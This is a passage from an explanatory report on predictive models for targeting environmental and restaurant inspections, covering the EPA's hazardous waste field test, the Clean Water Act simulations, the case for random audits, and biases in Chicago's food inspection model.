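All of these figures are relative increases in the hit rate, not the share of chosen sites that were in violation. The 80% and 82% are probably the same result, because 40 divided by 22 is 1.82 and Greenstone seems to have rounded down. The 79% is the better figure to cite because it comes from the research paper, while the 82% matches the preliminary rates. The backtest figure may have fallen from 50% to 46% because the researchers revised the model or the data, but none of these sources explains the change. The differences between 79%, 80% and 82%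 are much smaller than the sampling error of a test of ordinary size.

Surprisingly, the hazardous waste model did better in the field than on past data, whereas the rat model in Washington, D.C., did much worse. One possible explanation is that in the field the hazardous waste model could choose any eligible site, not only those that inspectors had already visited. If the agency had been overlooking a group of bad sites, only the field test could have revealed them. Some of the sites the model chose may have built up violations over a long time without a visit. Chance could also explain a difference of this size if the test was small.

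### What the gain would mean for 1,190 inspections

Greenstone turned the hit rates into a forecast for the whole country. The EPA carried out about 1,190 inspections under the hazardous waste law in fiscal year 2017. If all of them had followed the model, the number of additional severe violators found would have been

$$1{,}190 \times (0.40 - 0.22) \approx 214$$

That would be about 476 severe violators instead of 262. Alternatively, the agency could have found the original 262 with about 655 visits and saved the rest:

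$$1{,}190 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.22}{0.40}\right) \approx 535$$

Both figures assume that the model's hit rate stays at 40% however many sites inspectors visit. If the field test covered only the top few hundred sites, the rate would probably fall as inspectors worked further down the list, and the agency would find fewer than 214 extra violators. The estimate of 535 fewer visits is somewhat more reliable, because it requires the 40% rate to hold for only 655 visits.

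The 1,190 is also a count of inspections under the whole law, while the field test covered only large quantity generators. The EPA itself now seems to inspect far fewer of those. EPA OIG counted 682 EPA-led inspections of large generators over five years, or about 136 a year. At the field test's hit rates, using the model to choose all of them would find about 25 more severe violators a year. The count leaves out California and includes the pandemic, so the gain might be larger in a normal year, but probably not 214 more violators.

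Most of the potential gain is therefore in state inspections, because the states led about 1,550 inspections of large generators a year. The field test compared the model with the EPA's choices, so the gain over state inspectors' choices could be larger or smaller than the gain in the test.

Greenstone's two figures don't give recall, because calculating it requires the total number of severe violators, including those nobody inspected. The inspector general found 13,359 sites listed as large generators in the last two rounds of reporting. If 5% of them were in severe violation, there would be about 670 violators, and the model's 476 hits would give a recall of 71%. If 15% were, there would be about 2,000, and recall would be 24%. Even 1,190 perfectly targeted visits could then find only 59% of them.

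The agency's 22% cannot fill this gap, because the EPA did not pick those sites at random. But with the same number of visits and the same total number of violators, the test's 82% rise in hits is also an 82% rise in recall, whatever the starting level.

### How far the field test answers the selective labels problem

*Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that the training data came from about 2% of sites, which inspectors had not chosen at random. The researchers say they ran the field test because the backtest could not show how the model would perform across the full population.

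The 2% seems inconsistent with the inspector general's finding that inspectors reached 81% of large generators in five years. It may count only federal inspections, since the EPA's own visits cover about 2% of the inspector general's list each year. The inspection rate depends just as much on which generators are listed. *Predicting Environmental Waste Violations for Large Quantity Generators in New York* (Gervet, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) used records that listed roughly 9,200 large generators in the state, of which inspectors visited about 3% a year. The inspector general counted 261 in New York, including only those that had recently reported enough waste, and found that inspectors reached 74% of them in five years.

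A backtest by Gervet and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon University, shows the problems that selective labels cause. They ranked New York's generators and measured precision among the top 3%, or 276 sites. Many of those sites were not inspected in the test year, so the team calculated precision only from those that were. In one of the two best models, the top 3% had averaged 2.6 inspections over the previous five years, compared with 0.1 for the rest. Past inspections were one of the strongest predictors of risk, partly because a site without them could have no recorded violations. The team recommended a field trial and visits to previously uninspected sites.

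In a field test, inspectors visit high-scoring sites that the agency would have skipped and record what they find, which supplies the missing outcomes for those sites. The 40% therefore measures precision among the model's choices, whereas the backtest figure depended on assumptions about uninspected sites. If the model had only learned which sites the agency usually inspects, its list would have looked much like the agency's and produced a similar hit rate.

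The answer is only partial because inspectors still did not visit the sites that neither method chose. Some kinds of violator may have low scores only because nobody has caught one before, and a test restricted to top-ranked sites cannot detect them. The EPA's five-year coverage goal may help, because it requires inspectors to visit generators with low scores too.

### What counts as a violation

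The inspector general's report also shows how much a hit rate depends on what counts as a hit. All the rows below cover the same inspections of large generators between 2020 and 2024.

| Definition of a hit | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 4,661 inspections | 54% of inspections with a known outcome |
| Formal enforcement action | 861 actions | About 10 per 100 inspections |
| Formal action with a penalty | 535 actions | About 6 per 100 inspections |
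| Designation as a significant noncomplier | 395 sites | 7% of inspected sites |

These inspections found violations 54% of the time but serious violations only 7% of the time. A model has little room to improve on the 54% rate, because even perfect targeting could not double it, while the 7% rate could in principle rise many times over. Percentage gains from models with different labels are therefore not comparable, and neither are the early prototype's hit rate and the later model's 40%.

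Counting sites instead of inspections has a smaller effect on the violation rate. Among states with at least 50 large generators, the median state found a violation in 60% of inspections but at 69% of inspected sites, because a site inspected several times has several chances to fail.

Results also depend on who inspects. The EPA found at least one violation in 76% of the inspections it led, compared with 52% for state-led inspections and 85% for joint ones. Among states with at least 50 large generators, the rate ranged from 26% to 90%. Some of this variation may reflect better targeting, since the EPA inspects few sites in most states and can be selective, and some may reflect stricter inspectors. A label restricted to severe violations probably depends less on an inspector's strictness than "any violation" does, because inspectors are more likely to agree about a leaking drum than about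 a paperwork error.

The 22% from the field test does not match any of these rates. The inspector general's data include 682 EPA-led inspections and 67 significant noncomplier designations attributed to the agency, about one for every ten inspections. Either the researchers used a broader definition of "severe" or the sites in the test were worse than those the agency has visited since.

### National use and shrinking capacity

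Greenstone said in 2018 that the EPA planned to add the model to an online tool for government inspectors after the field test ended, so that states could also use it. According to the E&E Lab's project page, the agency later decided to introduce the model nationwide and set up a National Targeting Center, which would offer similar models to regional and state offices. The lab's home page now says that the EPA uses the model to "inform" the choice of hazardous waste sites to inspect across the country.

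Federal agencies must publish a list of the ways they use AI. EPA published its 2025 list, the *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, in February 2026 and updated it in April and May. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) identifies item 78 as a tool, trained on past compliance data, that prioritizes inspections and enforcement for large quantity generators of hazardous waste. It is the only system in the inventory that EPA both has in use and classes as "high-impact". EPA kept another tool out of that class because its output is not the principal basis for a decision, so the listing suggests that the risk scores substantially influence the agency's decisions.

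The exception is EPA's October 2025 AI strategy, which still described enforcement targeting as a proof-of-concept model (EPA, 2025). That description came from an older inventory, retrieved in August 2024, so the 2026 listing is the better guide to current practice.

The agency is using the model while its capacity to inspect is under pressure. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 8,296 inspections under all environmental laws in fiscal year 2025, down from 8,611 the year before but far above the pandemic low of 3,201. It gives no separate figure for hazardous waste. Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026) compiled one from the agency's database in *Making America Polluted Again*, written for the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a research network highly critical of the current EPA. They count 1,315 inspection activities for solid and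 hazardous waste between 21 January and 30 November 2025, the fewest for those months in any year since 2005 except 2020. The average under the George W. Bush and Obama administrations was well over 3,000.

A rise in the hit rate from 22% to 40% would make up for a 45% cut in visits. The drop since those years is more than 55%, so on these figures the model could not have offset it even if inspectors had followed it everywhere. The comparison is rough because the count of activities includes some work other than site visits. Sellers and colleagues also report that fewer than 400 hazardous waste inspections found violations in both 2024 and 2025, against an average of about 521 since 2005. Those figures cover all violations and depend on how many visits the agency makes, so they do not show that the model failed. A hit rate from national use would settle the question, but the lab has not published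 one.

The EPA's capacity for inspections may shrink further. The president's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed cutting the agency's spending on compliance monitoring from $107 million to $69 million, and the number of inspections generally follows the number of staff (EPA, *Fiscal Year 2026 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations*, 2025).

### The planned Clean Air Act trial

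The field test measured what inspectors found at the sites on each list, but not whether they would use the scores if they were free to ignore them. That freedom is closer to how the agency describes its national use of the scores. The same research group plans to study that question with a model for air pollution inspections that it built at the EPA's request. The group estimates that the air model could almost double the rate at which inspections detect violations.

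J-PAL describes the plan as a randomized trial in which some inspectors would receive the risk scores earlier than others. The researchers would compare inspections and pollution between the groups using agency records and satellite data. They would also survey and interview inspectors before and after to learn whether their beliefs and strategies changed and what kept them from using the scores.

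How often inspectors follow a model can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose the air model had the hit rates of the hazardous waste test, 40% for its own choices and 22% for the inspectors'. If inspectors followed it for only a third of their visits, the overall hit rate would be 28%, and most of the potential gain would be lost. Inspectors could do better if they rejected the model's weaker suggestions and kept the stronger ones, or worse if they did the reverse, a problem that also arose with restaurant inspectors in Boston. The trial would compare inspectors with and without access to the model, so its results would reflect both these reactions and the quality of the scores.

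## Clean water inspections in the United States and the effect of budget rules

The EPA and state governments regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, and inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year. In 2018 Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, then graduate students at Stanford University, simulated how many violations inspectors could find if a model chose the sites. Inspectors could find up to seven times as many as under current practice with the fewest limits on where they could go, and about twice as many with more limits, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018).

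### How the simulation worked

The researchers trained a series of models on past inspections to predict whether a facility would fail an inspection, using predictors including its location, industry and inspection history. They then scored every facility, including those never inspected, and allocated inspections by score in four scenarios. Each scenario imposed different institutional constraints, such as limits on inspection budgets or rules on how often to inspect.

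The researchers also used the scores to predict how many violations the visits would find. For example, 100 visits to facilities with a score of 0.6 would be expected to find 60 violations. Unlike the hazardous waste model, the clean water models were not tested in the field, so the accuracy of the estimated gain depends on how well the scores are calibrated. Calibration is hardest to verify for facilities with no inspection history. Choosing the highest-scoring facilities from a very long list also biases the estimate upwards, since some rank high only because the model overestimated their risk.

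Because a hit rate can't exceed 100%, the sevenfold figure is possible with the same number of visits only if at most one visit in seven (14%) finds a violation now. That seems low, since 60% to 75% of major facilities report being out of compliance, according to *Innovations for environmental compliance* (2020), a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). But there are only about 7,000 major facilities, and failing an inspection is different from reporting a discharge above the limit.

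The doubled hit rate is the safer figure to cite, and SIEPR says it is possible without extra inspections. It would have made up for the fall in federal inspections under all environmental laws from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017, but not for the larger fall by 2025.

The E&E Lab, which built the hazardous waste model, is developing another for clean water inspections. It uses satellite data to detect when and where facilities release pollutants.

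### How budget rules reduce the gain

Stanford News calls the scenario with the fewest constraints unlikely in the real world. One reason is that the EPA has delegated the permit programme to 47 states (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021, *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*). As with the regional offices described earlier, inspectors can't move freely to wherever the scores are highest. Regulators may also have to visit every facility periodically, whatever its score.

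Stanford News does not report the loss from each constraint separately, but an invented example shows how the losses arise. Two states each have 1,000 facilities and enough staff for 100 inspections. In the first state, 200 facilities have a 60% chance of failing an inspection. In the second, only 20 do. The remaining facilities in both states have a 5% chance.

| How the regulators choose 200 visits | Expected hits | Multiple of random choice |
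|---|---|---|
| At random within each state | 22 | 1 |
| Highest scores in the two states combined | 120 | 5.4 |
| Highest scores, with 100 visits in each state | 76 | 3.4 |
| Highest scores, with every facility visited at least once in 20 years | 71 | 3.2 |
| Highest scores, with both limits | 54 | 2.4 |

With fixed state budgets, the second state runs out of high-risk facilities after 20 visits and uses the other 80 on facilities with a 5% chance of failing, while 100 high-risk facilities in the first state go unvisited. Fixed budgets would not reduce the expected number of failing facilities found if the high-risk facilities were spread across the states in the same proportion as the inspectors.

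The 20-year rule takes up 100 visits a year, and only about 11 of those go to high-risk facilities. The rule alone reduces the number of hits by 49, and the state budgets alone reduce it by 44. Together they reduce it by 66, less than the sum of 93, because the second state already visits so many low-risk facilities that it loses no more hits under the 20-year rule. The drop from seven times to two in the Stanford simulation therefore can't be split into a fixed amount for each constraint, since the effect of each depends on which others already apply.

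Few regulators would want to recover all of the lost gain, because the combined ranking would cut the second state's visits from 100 to at most 20 and leave its other 980 facilities with no prospect of an inspection.

### Predicting a breach or predicting its size

Unlike most other inspectorates, water regulators have outcome data for sites that nobody has visited, because permit holders test their own discharges and report the results, usually every month. This greatly reduces the problem of selective labels, provided the reports are honest and are actually submitted. Many are not, and failure to report accounts for over half of the facilities that the EPA classes as in "significant noncompliance", its category for the most serious violations.

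In 2019 the EPA set out to halve the share of facilities in significant noncompliance by 2022. A facility can enter this category by exceeding its limit for a pollutant by any amount in four months out of six, or by a set margin in two months out of six. The margin is 40% for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and 20% for toxic ones. The classification doesn't otherwise depend on the size of the breach, although breaches vary widely. Benami and colleagues looked at 1,590 facilities in the category that had individual permits and reported nitrogen discharges. When the percentages above the limits were added up across facilities, the half with the smallest breaches accounted for 1.8% of the total, and a single facility accounted for 40%.

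An agency can therefore rank facilities by the probability of a breach or by its expected size. Suppose a rural sewage plant has a 90% chance of exceeding its limit and would exceed it by 50%. A city plant has a 50% chance and would exceed its limit by 400%. The rural plant ranks first by probability, but the city plant ranks first by expected size, because its expected excess is 0.5 × 400% = 200%, compared with 0.9 × 50% = 45% for the rural plant.

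Benami and colleagues compared the two approaches in a backtest on 40,594 permits. They trained two random forests on the same 27 predictors, including past discharges and compliance history. One predicted whether a facility would be in significant noncompliance because of its discharges in the last quarter of 2019. The other predicted a score for the size of its breaches:

$$E = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{40} + \sum_j \frac{p_j}{20}$$

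Here $p_i$ is the percentage by which a discharge of a conventional pollutant exceeds its limit, and $p_j$ is the same percentage for a toxic pollutant. A discharge 80% over the limit adds 2 to the score if the pollutant is conventional and 4 if it is toxic. Each model picked 1,392 facilities, half the number that the researchers expected to be in significant noncompliance, so recall could not exceed about 50%.

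| What the model predicted | Picks in significant noncompliance | Average breach score | Average minority share of local population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a breach | 97% | 116 | 16.7% |
| Size of the breach | 87% | 210 | 19% |

The model that predicted size found about 140 fewer violators, but the breaches at the facilities it selected were 81% larger in total. Those facilities were also in more densely populated areas, with an average of nearly 700 people per square mile, against about 400 for the other model. Local incomes were about the same. Because about half of the facilities were on both lists, the difference in minority share among the rest must have been about twice the overall difference, or between four and five percentage points.

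Better prediction would not remove the difference. When Benami and colleagues drew up both lists from actual discharges instead of predictions, ranking by the size of the breach still favoured denser areas with larger minority populations, because the largest breaches tended to be there. Of the facilities it picked, 18.7% were in areas that the EPA's screening tool flags as environmentally vulnerable, compared with 13.5% for ranking by noncompliance.

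The category depends on six months of discharges, and the model already had data for the first three when it made its forecast, so the 97% is not comparable with the hit rates of inspections.

Ranking facilities by the size of their violations has weaknesses. The score measures the excess over a facility's own limit, not the harm done, so a plant that discharges 150 units against a limit of 100 counts the same as one that discharges 1,500 against a limit of 1,000. Size is also harder to predict. The model's typical error was 240, not much better than the 288 from always guessing the average, mainly because it did badly on a few extreme polluters. A facility barely over its limit may also be cheaper to bring back into compliance. The second list, ranked by size, is still better if the aim is to reduce pollution, but a target for the noncompliance rate pushes an agency towards the first. Workplace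 safety researchers faced a similar choice and ranked sites by injuries prevented.

Before any model ranked facilities, the EPA had also chosen to count only those with individual permits in its initiative. This left out about 37,800 facilities with general permits. A general permit covers many similar dischargers at once. The type of permit often depends on the state, and 42% of sewage treatment plants had general ones. Facilities with general permits were in areas with an average minority share of 24%, compared with about 19% for those with individual permits.

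Serious violations of the Clean Water Act remain common. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted 3,001 facilities in the EPA's database with long-standing significant noncompliance as of January 2026.

### Why some visits should stay random

In both the Stanford simulation and the comparison of the two lists, every visit or warning went to the facilities with the highest scores, except where the constraints required otherwise. Stanford News reports that Hino, Benami and Brooks suggested also choosing some facilities at random.

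The strongest reason for random inspections is that an agency can't reliably estimate its base rate or its recall without them. According to SIEPR, some of the best evidence on environmental noncompliance still comes from random samples that the EPA inspected in the early 2000s. In one sample, 61% of municipalities with combined storm and waste sewers lacked the minimum controls against overflows.

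The number of visits this takes depends very little on the number of facilities. For a base rate $p$ and a margin of error $m$, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a margin of three percentage points, the number of random visits needed, $n$, is at most about 1,070, when half of all facilities are in violation. If regulators make close to 30,000 clean water visits a year, that is about 4% of them, so a large national programme can measure its base rate with a small share of its visits. The hypothetical agency described earlier, with a base rate of 8%, would need about 310 random visits out of its 500. A small agency may therefore have to accept a wider margin or combine several years of visits.

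Random visits also provide labels from low-scoring sites, which makes the model harder to manipulate. In *Beyond Ads*, Henderson and colleagues describe how a group of similar taxpayers could pool their money and fight every audit. After enough failed audits, the algorithm might give the whole group low scores and never select it again. Some random audits would keep the group in the data.

The third argument for random visits is deterrence. Facilities that know they have low scores may relax their standards, and random visits give each of them some chance of being caught. But if inspectors visit 10% of facilities a year and choose a tenth of those at random, a low-scoring facility has only a 1% chance of a visit. A firm that cared only about money would then comply only if the fine was more than 100 times what it saved by breaking the rules.

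Evidence on whether firms and taxpayers respond to the threat of inspection is mixed. SIEPR cites a Danish experiment in which taxpayers reported more income after letters warned them of a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. In Norway, manufacturers committed fewer hazardous waste violations after an audit, but a notice that audits would become more frequent had no effect. A 1% chance of inspection is far below the chances stated in the Danish letters, so deterrence alone is a weak argument for choosing a small share of inspections at random.

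### What random visits cost

Every random visit takes the place of one to a higher-scoring site. If a share $r$ of visits is random, the hit rate falls by roughly

$$r \times (\text{hit rate of the model's picks} - \text{base rate})$$

For the hazardous waste model, choosing a tenth of inspections at random would lower the overall hit rate from 40% to about 37%, assuming a base rate of 10%.

The IRS simulation by Henderson and colleagues, cited earlier for its estimates of unpaid tax, also measured this cost. It selected 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 for tax years 2006 to 2014. The last column of the table below shows the formula's prediction, with dollars in place of hits.

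| Share of audits chosen at random | Tax recovered | Loss | Recovery predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43.6 million | – | $43.6 million |
| 10% | $41.3 million | 5% | $40.5 million |
| 20% | $38.7 million | 11% | $37.4 million |
| 40% | $33.1 million | 24% | $31.2 million |
| All | $12.7 million | 71% | $12.7 million |

The actual losses were slightly smaller than the formula predicts, probably because random audits replace the lowest-ranked facilities on the list, which are less valuable to inspect than the average facility selected. The loss at 10% was also within the simulation's margin of error.

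The loss in hits was even smaller. If a hit is an audit that changes the tax owed by at least $200, the share of audits that were hits fell from 63.5% with no random audits to 61.7% when a tenth were random. That is about 11 fewer hits a year out of 381. Choosing every return at random would have produced about 281 hits a year.

In exchange, the error in the model's estimate of average underreporting fell from 16.4% to 6.1%. Some error remained because the estimate still relied on the model. Using the random audits alone would avoid that error, but 60 audits a year are too few for a precise estimate. The standard deviation of such an estimate was 37% of the true value, and still 21% with 240 random audits a year.

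These results may understate the value of random audits. Henderson and colleagues drew their whole pool from the IRS's random research audits. The pool's make-up changed from year to year, so the model kept getting data on new kinds of taxpayers even when it always chose the highest predicted yield. They warn that an agency with a larger population and budget might need more deliberate exploration.

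### Long-run effects in a simulated sector

The tax simulation treated taxpayers' behaviour as fixed, but firms may react to how an agency chooses its targets. Sedee (2019) modelled these reactions over 100 rounds of inspections in *Creating a bias in inspection data*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology with supervisors from the Dutch food safety authority. The thesis used no real inspection records. Its agent-based model is a computer simulation in which each firm and inspector follows its own simple rules.

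In every round, each firm estimates its chance of being inspected and decides whether to comply. The most calculating firms break the rules whenever complying would cost more than the fine they expect. Others break them only for a larger gain, and some always comply. After being caught, a firm raises its estimate, then gradually lowers it if inspectors don't return. Inspectors choose some firms at random and the rest by a risk estimate, which combines each firm's record with characteristics that seemed to be associated with violations in earlier inspections.

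Replacing random visits with targeted ones generally raised compliance, and the gain grew fairly steadily with the targeted share. The quality of the inspectors' data remained good until targeted visits exceeded about 80% of the total, then fell sharply. Sedee measured data quality by how closely the inspectors' estimates of the risk factors matched the true ones. The estimates deteriorated most for characteristics that had little influence on which firms were chosen, so inspectors would have been slow to notice if one of those became important.

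Targeting also distorted the inspectors' view of compliance across the sector. The compliance rate they observed was never more than 20 percentage points from the true rate when all visits were random, but the gap reached 65 points when all visits were targeted. Inspectors overestimated compliance more often than they underestimated it, even though they were looking for violators. This happened because firms under frequent inspection began to comply, while firms less inclined to break the rules noticed that they were not being inspected and began to break them.

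The balance between gains and losses depended on the sector:

- **Number of firms:** targeting had the most potential in sectors with many firms, provided there were enough inspectors to cover them.
- **Number of inspectors:** with few inspectors, the data were poor even before targeting made them worse. Sedee warns against using a model as a reason to cut inspections.
- **Compliance level:** where compliance was low, targeting brought larger gains and did less damage to the data. Where it was already high, the gains were smaller and the damage greater, because inspectors concentrated on a small and untypical group.

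Sedee suggests keeping roughly 10% to 20% of visits random, depending on the sector. That range is less certain than the general pattern. The simulated inspectors used a crude method of prediction, but after visiting a firm they knew exactly how inclined it was to break the rules, which no real inspector can know. Sedee also compared targeting only with random visits, not with inspectors' own judgement, which can have some of the same side effects as targeting. One Dutch inspectorate already aims to choose 10% of its catering inspections at random. It makes about 20,000 of these inspections a year among some 120,000 businesses.

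## Restaurant inspections in Chicago, where every site is visited

The hazardous waste and clean water models select which sites get an inspection. Chicago's rules require inspectors to visit every food establishment eventually, so the restaurant model the city put into use in 2015 was built to change only the order of visits. In a simulation on past inspections, inspectors following the model's order would have reached places with critical violations about a week earlier on average. It is unknown whether this also happened in practice.

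### Time to detection

Suppose inspectors visit all $n$ sites in a cycle and $P$ of them are in violation. If each violation lasts until an inspector arrives, any order of visits finds all $P$. Precision over the whole cycle is then $P/n$, which is the base rate, and recall is 100%. No model can improve either figure. A better order can only bring the hits forward, so the natural measure is the average time to detection:

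$$\bar{t} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of days between the start of the cycle and the visit to violator $i$. If inspectors spread their visits evenly over $T$ days, a random order gives an average $t_i$ of $T/2$. A perfect order, with all the violators first, gives $T/2 \times P/n$.

### How many sites inspectors reached

Chicago had over 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to the project's web page, the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. With so few staff, the city did not make all the visits its rules required. An audit found that only 43.9% of restaurants and similar establishments received all their required visits in 2015, the model's first year, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required*.

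| Type of establishment | Routine visits required | Share that received them |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, such as restaurants | Two in 2015 | 43.9% |
| Medium-risk, such as grocery stores | One in 2015 | 80.1% |
| Low-risk, such as bars | One in 2014 or 2015 | 24.8% |

About 3,300 low-risk places therefore went two years without a routine inspection. The health department could not tell the auditors when, if ever, it had last met the standard, and the auditors estimated that it needed at least 56 more inspectors. The problem persisted in 2019, when inspectors carried out 317 full inspections of low-risk places, which numbered about 3,000, according to Castañeda (2021), *Food Protection Services and Health Code Enforcement*, a presentation by the manager of the city's food inspectors.

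When inspectors run out of time before finishing a list, its order also determines which restaurants miss a visit. Chicago's model was therefore partly a selection model, whatever its designers intended. The shortage of inspectors probably mattered more than the order of their visits, because a restaurant that misses one of its two yearly visits waits about six months longer for an inspection, while the model's estimated gain was a week.

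### The model and the daily schedule

The city published the model's code and training data. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) used them for the first independent analysis, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*.

The model is a logistic regression, a much simpler method than the random forests used for hazardous waste. It adds up the weighted predictors for each site and converts the total into a probability, $p$:

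$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_{16}x_{16}$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of a violation. Raising a predictor by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, so anyone can read each predictor's effect from its weight.

A visit counts as a hit if the inspector cites at least one of 14 critical violations, which the city's food code defined as immediate health hazards. Inspectors found the most common one, food kept at the wrong temperature, on about 9% of routine visits. The model gives no extra weight to a restaurant likely to have several critical violations.

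Ten of the 16 predictors describe the site and its surroundings:

- **Record:** whether the last visit found a critical violation, whether it found a serious one (the next level down), and how long ago it took place.
- **Business:** whether its licence is more than four years old, and whether it can serve alcohol or sell tobacco.
- **Surroundings:** the day's high temperature, and recent burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for garbage carts nearby.

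The other six identify a group of inspectors. To protect individuals' privacy, the city sorted its inspectors into six groups and named them after the colours of Chicago's train lines. Kannan and colleagues describe the predictor as the group that last inspected the site, but Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, describe it as the group making the current visit. The city's project page supports the second description, since it lists "Inspector assigned" among the predictors.

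The health department began using the scores in its daily work in February 2015, according to a CityLab article quoted in *Chicago leads in predicting food safety violations* (Braverman, 2016). A manager still assigned the inspections, but now used the algorithm to draw up the schedule. The manager also considered practical constraints and expert knowledge, so the order of inspections could differ from the ranking. Inspectors did not see the scores.

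The city kept its older risk categories. *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, 2015) states that the department was using the model to order visits among the highest-risk establishments before inspecting the rest.

### The test on past inspections

The city's analysts trained the model on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. They tested it on the 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, which inspectors had made in their usual order without any scores. Afterwards the analysts scored each of those sites and reassigned the visit dates, giving the earliest dates to the sites with the highest scores. They kept the number of visits on each day and the inspector for each site the same.

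Inspectors had found critical violations at 258 of the sites, or 16%.

| | Actual order | Model's order |
|---|---|---|
| Violators found in the first half | 141 (55%) | 178 (69%) |
| Violators found in the second half | 117 (45%) | 80 (31%) |
| Total | 258 | 258 |

If inspectors had followed the model's order, about 22% of visits in the first half and 10% in the second would have found a critical violation. The overall rate would still have been 16%, but inspectors would have reached violators an average of 7.4 days sooner.

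Inspectors would take about 30 days to reach the average violator if they visited sites in random order over those 61 days, and about five days in a perfect order. The model therefore achieved roughly 30% of the possible improvement.

The gain also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and inspectors would have reached some violators later than they actually did. If the gains followed a bell curve, that would be true of nearly two in five violators.

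The test assumes that a violation found on one date would have been present on any other date in the two months. That is doubtful for food temperature, the most common problem. Kannan and colleagues compared 8,783 inspections at 51 restaurant chains and found that temperature-related violations were more common in warmer months. A fridge that was too warm in early September might have passed in late October.

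### Why the gain may not repeat

The test counted days from 1 September, not from the day a violation began. Suppose inspectors visit every restaurant once in each 180-day cycle, and one restaurant's visit always falls on day 170. If a new model moves that visit to day 10, the next visit comes only 20 days after the last one, but later visits are again 180 days apart. A violation that starts at a random time between those later visits still lasts 90 days on average before an inspector arrives.

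A fixed order finds violations sooner only in the first cycle. To keep finding them sooner, the city has to change the order as new information arrives, such as a cluster of sanitation complaints near a restaurant. Some of Chicago's predictors change from month to month, but their weights are small. Visiting risky restaurants more often would have a lasting effect, and the city's risk categories already provide for that on paper. Singh and colleagues point out that they treated scheduling as a single, static problem, although inspections are ongoing.

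### What inspection records show after 2015

Nobody knows when inspectors would have reached each restaurant without the model, so the time saved can't be calculated from the records. Kannan and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of time savings in 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections from January 2010 to June 2018. They reasoned that if routine visits were catching problems sooner, customers would have fewer to complain about. After 2015, the hit rate should then have held steady or risen for routine visits and held steady or fallen for complaint visits.

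Both rose. On routine visits, inspectors cited five of the 14 critical violations more often than before, including food temperature and handwashing violations, and cited cross-contamination less often. Kannan and colleagues suggest two explanations unrelated to the model. The mix of restaurants may have changed as some opened and others closed, or better training may have made inspectors stricter. Health department staff told them that changes made after feedback from the state could also explain the rise.

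These results don't show that the model failed. Stricter inspectors would find more violations on every kind of visit, which could hide a real improvement. The expected effect was also small, because a week is only about 4% of the six months between a high-risk restaurant's scheduled visits. The city could have learned more by using the model's order for a random half of its restaurants and the old order for the other half.

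A higher hit rate is hard to interpret. It is a success if inspectors are finding problems they used to miss, but it could also mean that restaurants are getting worse. If inspections worked perfectly to make kitchens safer, inspectors would find nothing. A system that flags only a few restaurants, like one based on web searches that Chicago tried, can also reach a high rate more easily than a model that has to schedule them all.

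The ranking itself could even raise the rate. Kannan and colleagues note that inspectors who see a restaurant early in their schedule may guess that it has a high score and inspect it more closely. Time to detection avoids some of these problems, but it still depends on what inspectors choose to record.

### How inspectors' habits enter the scores

The survey *Beyond Ads* warned about differences between inspectors, and in Chicago these differences were very large. The table shows Singh and colleagues' figures for each inspector group's weight in the model and how often its inspectors cited a critical violation.

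| Inspector group | Weight | Effect on the odds | Visits with a critical violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1.555 | × 4.7 | 40.8% |
| Blue | 0.950 | × 2.6 | 25.5% |
| Orange | 0.202 | × 1.2 | 13.8% |
| Green | −0.244 | × 0.8 | 9.7% |
| Yellow | −0.697 | × 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Brown | −1.306 | × 0.3 | 2.5% |

A restaurant with a 10% chance of a critical violation before the model accounts for the inspector scores 34% with a purple inspector and 3% with a brown one. If its last visit had found both a serious and a critical violation, its score with a brown inspector would still be only 6%. A restaurant with a bad record can therefore rank far below one with a clean record because of who inspects it.

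The difference between the groups comes mainly from the inspectors, not from the restaurants they were assigned. Singh and colleagues looked at places that inspectors from more than one group had visited, and the rates hardly changed. Purple inspectors cited critical violations on 40.2% of these visits and brown inspectors on 2.5%. Inspectors have discretion, and some prefer to help an owner fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean careless work.

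This makes the label a poor measure of danger for the city's purposes. Some restaurants that passed a visit from an inspector in the brown group probably deserve more attention than some that an inspector in the purple group cited. The test measures how well the model predicts which visits will produce a citation, and the model can do that quite well by using the inspector's identity.

### Who gets the early visits

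Inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city, so their habits also affect neighbourhoods. Purple inspectors made 98% of their visits in the central, North and Far North areas and none in the Southwest, Northwest or Far Southeast. Brown inspectors made 80% of theirs in the West, Northwest, Southwest and Far Southwest.

Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation on 16 periods of 60 days. In the actual schedules, inspectors found critical violations at about the same average time in all nine areas. With the model's order, they would have found them sooner than the city average in four areas and later in five, by at least ten days in two of those five. Much of the gain in the favoured areas came from scheduling all their inspections earlier, including those that found nothing. Singh and colleagues also checked for differences by race and income. They expected larger differences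 because Chicago is so segregated, but found only small effects, which they treat as a null result.

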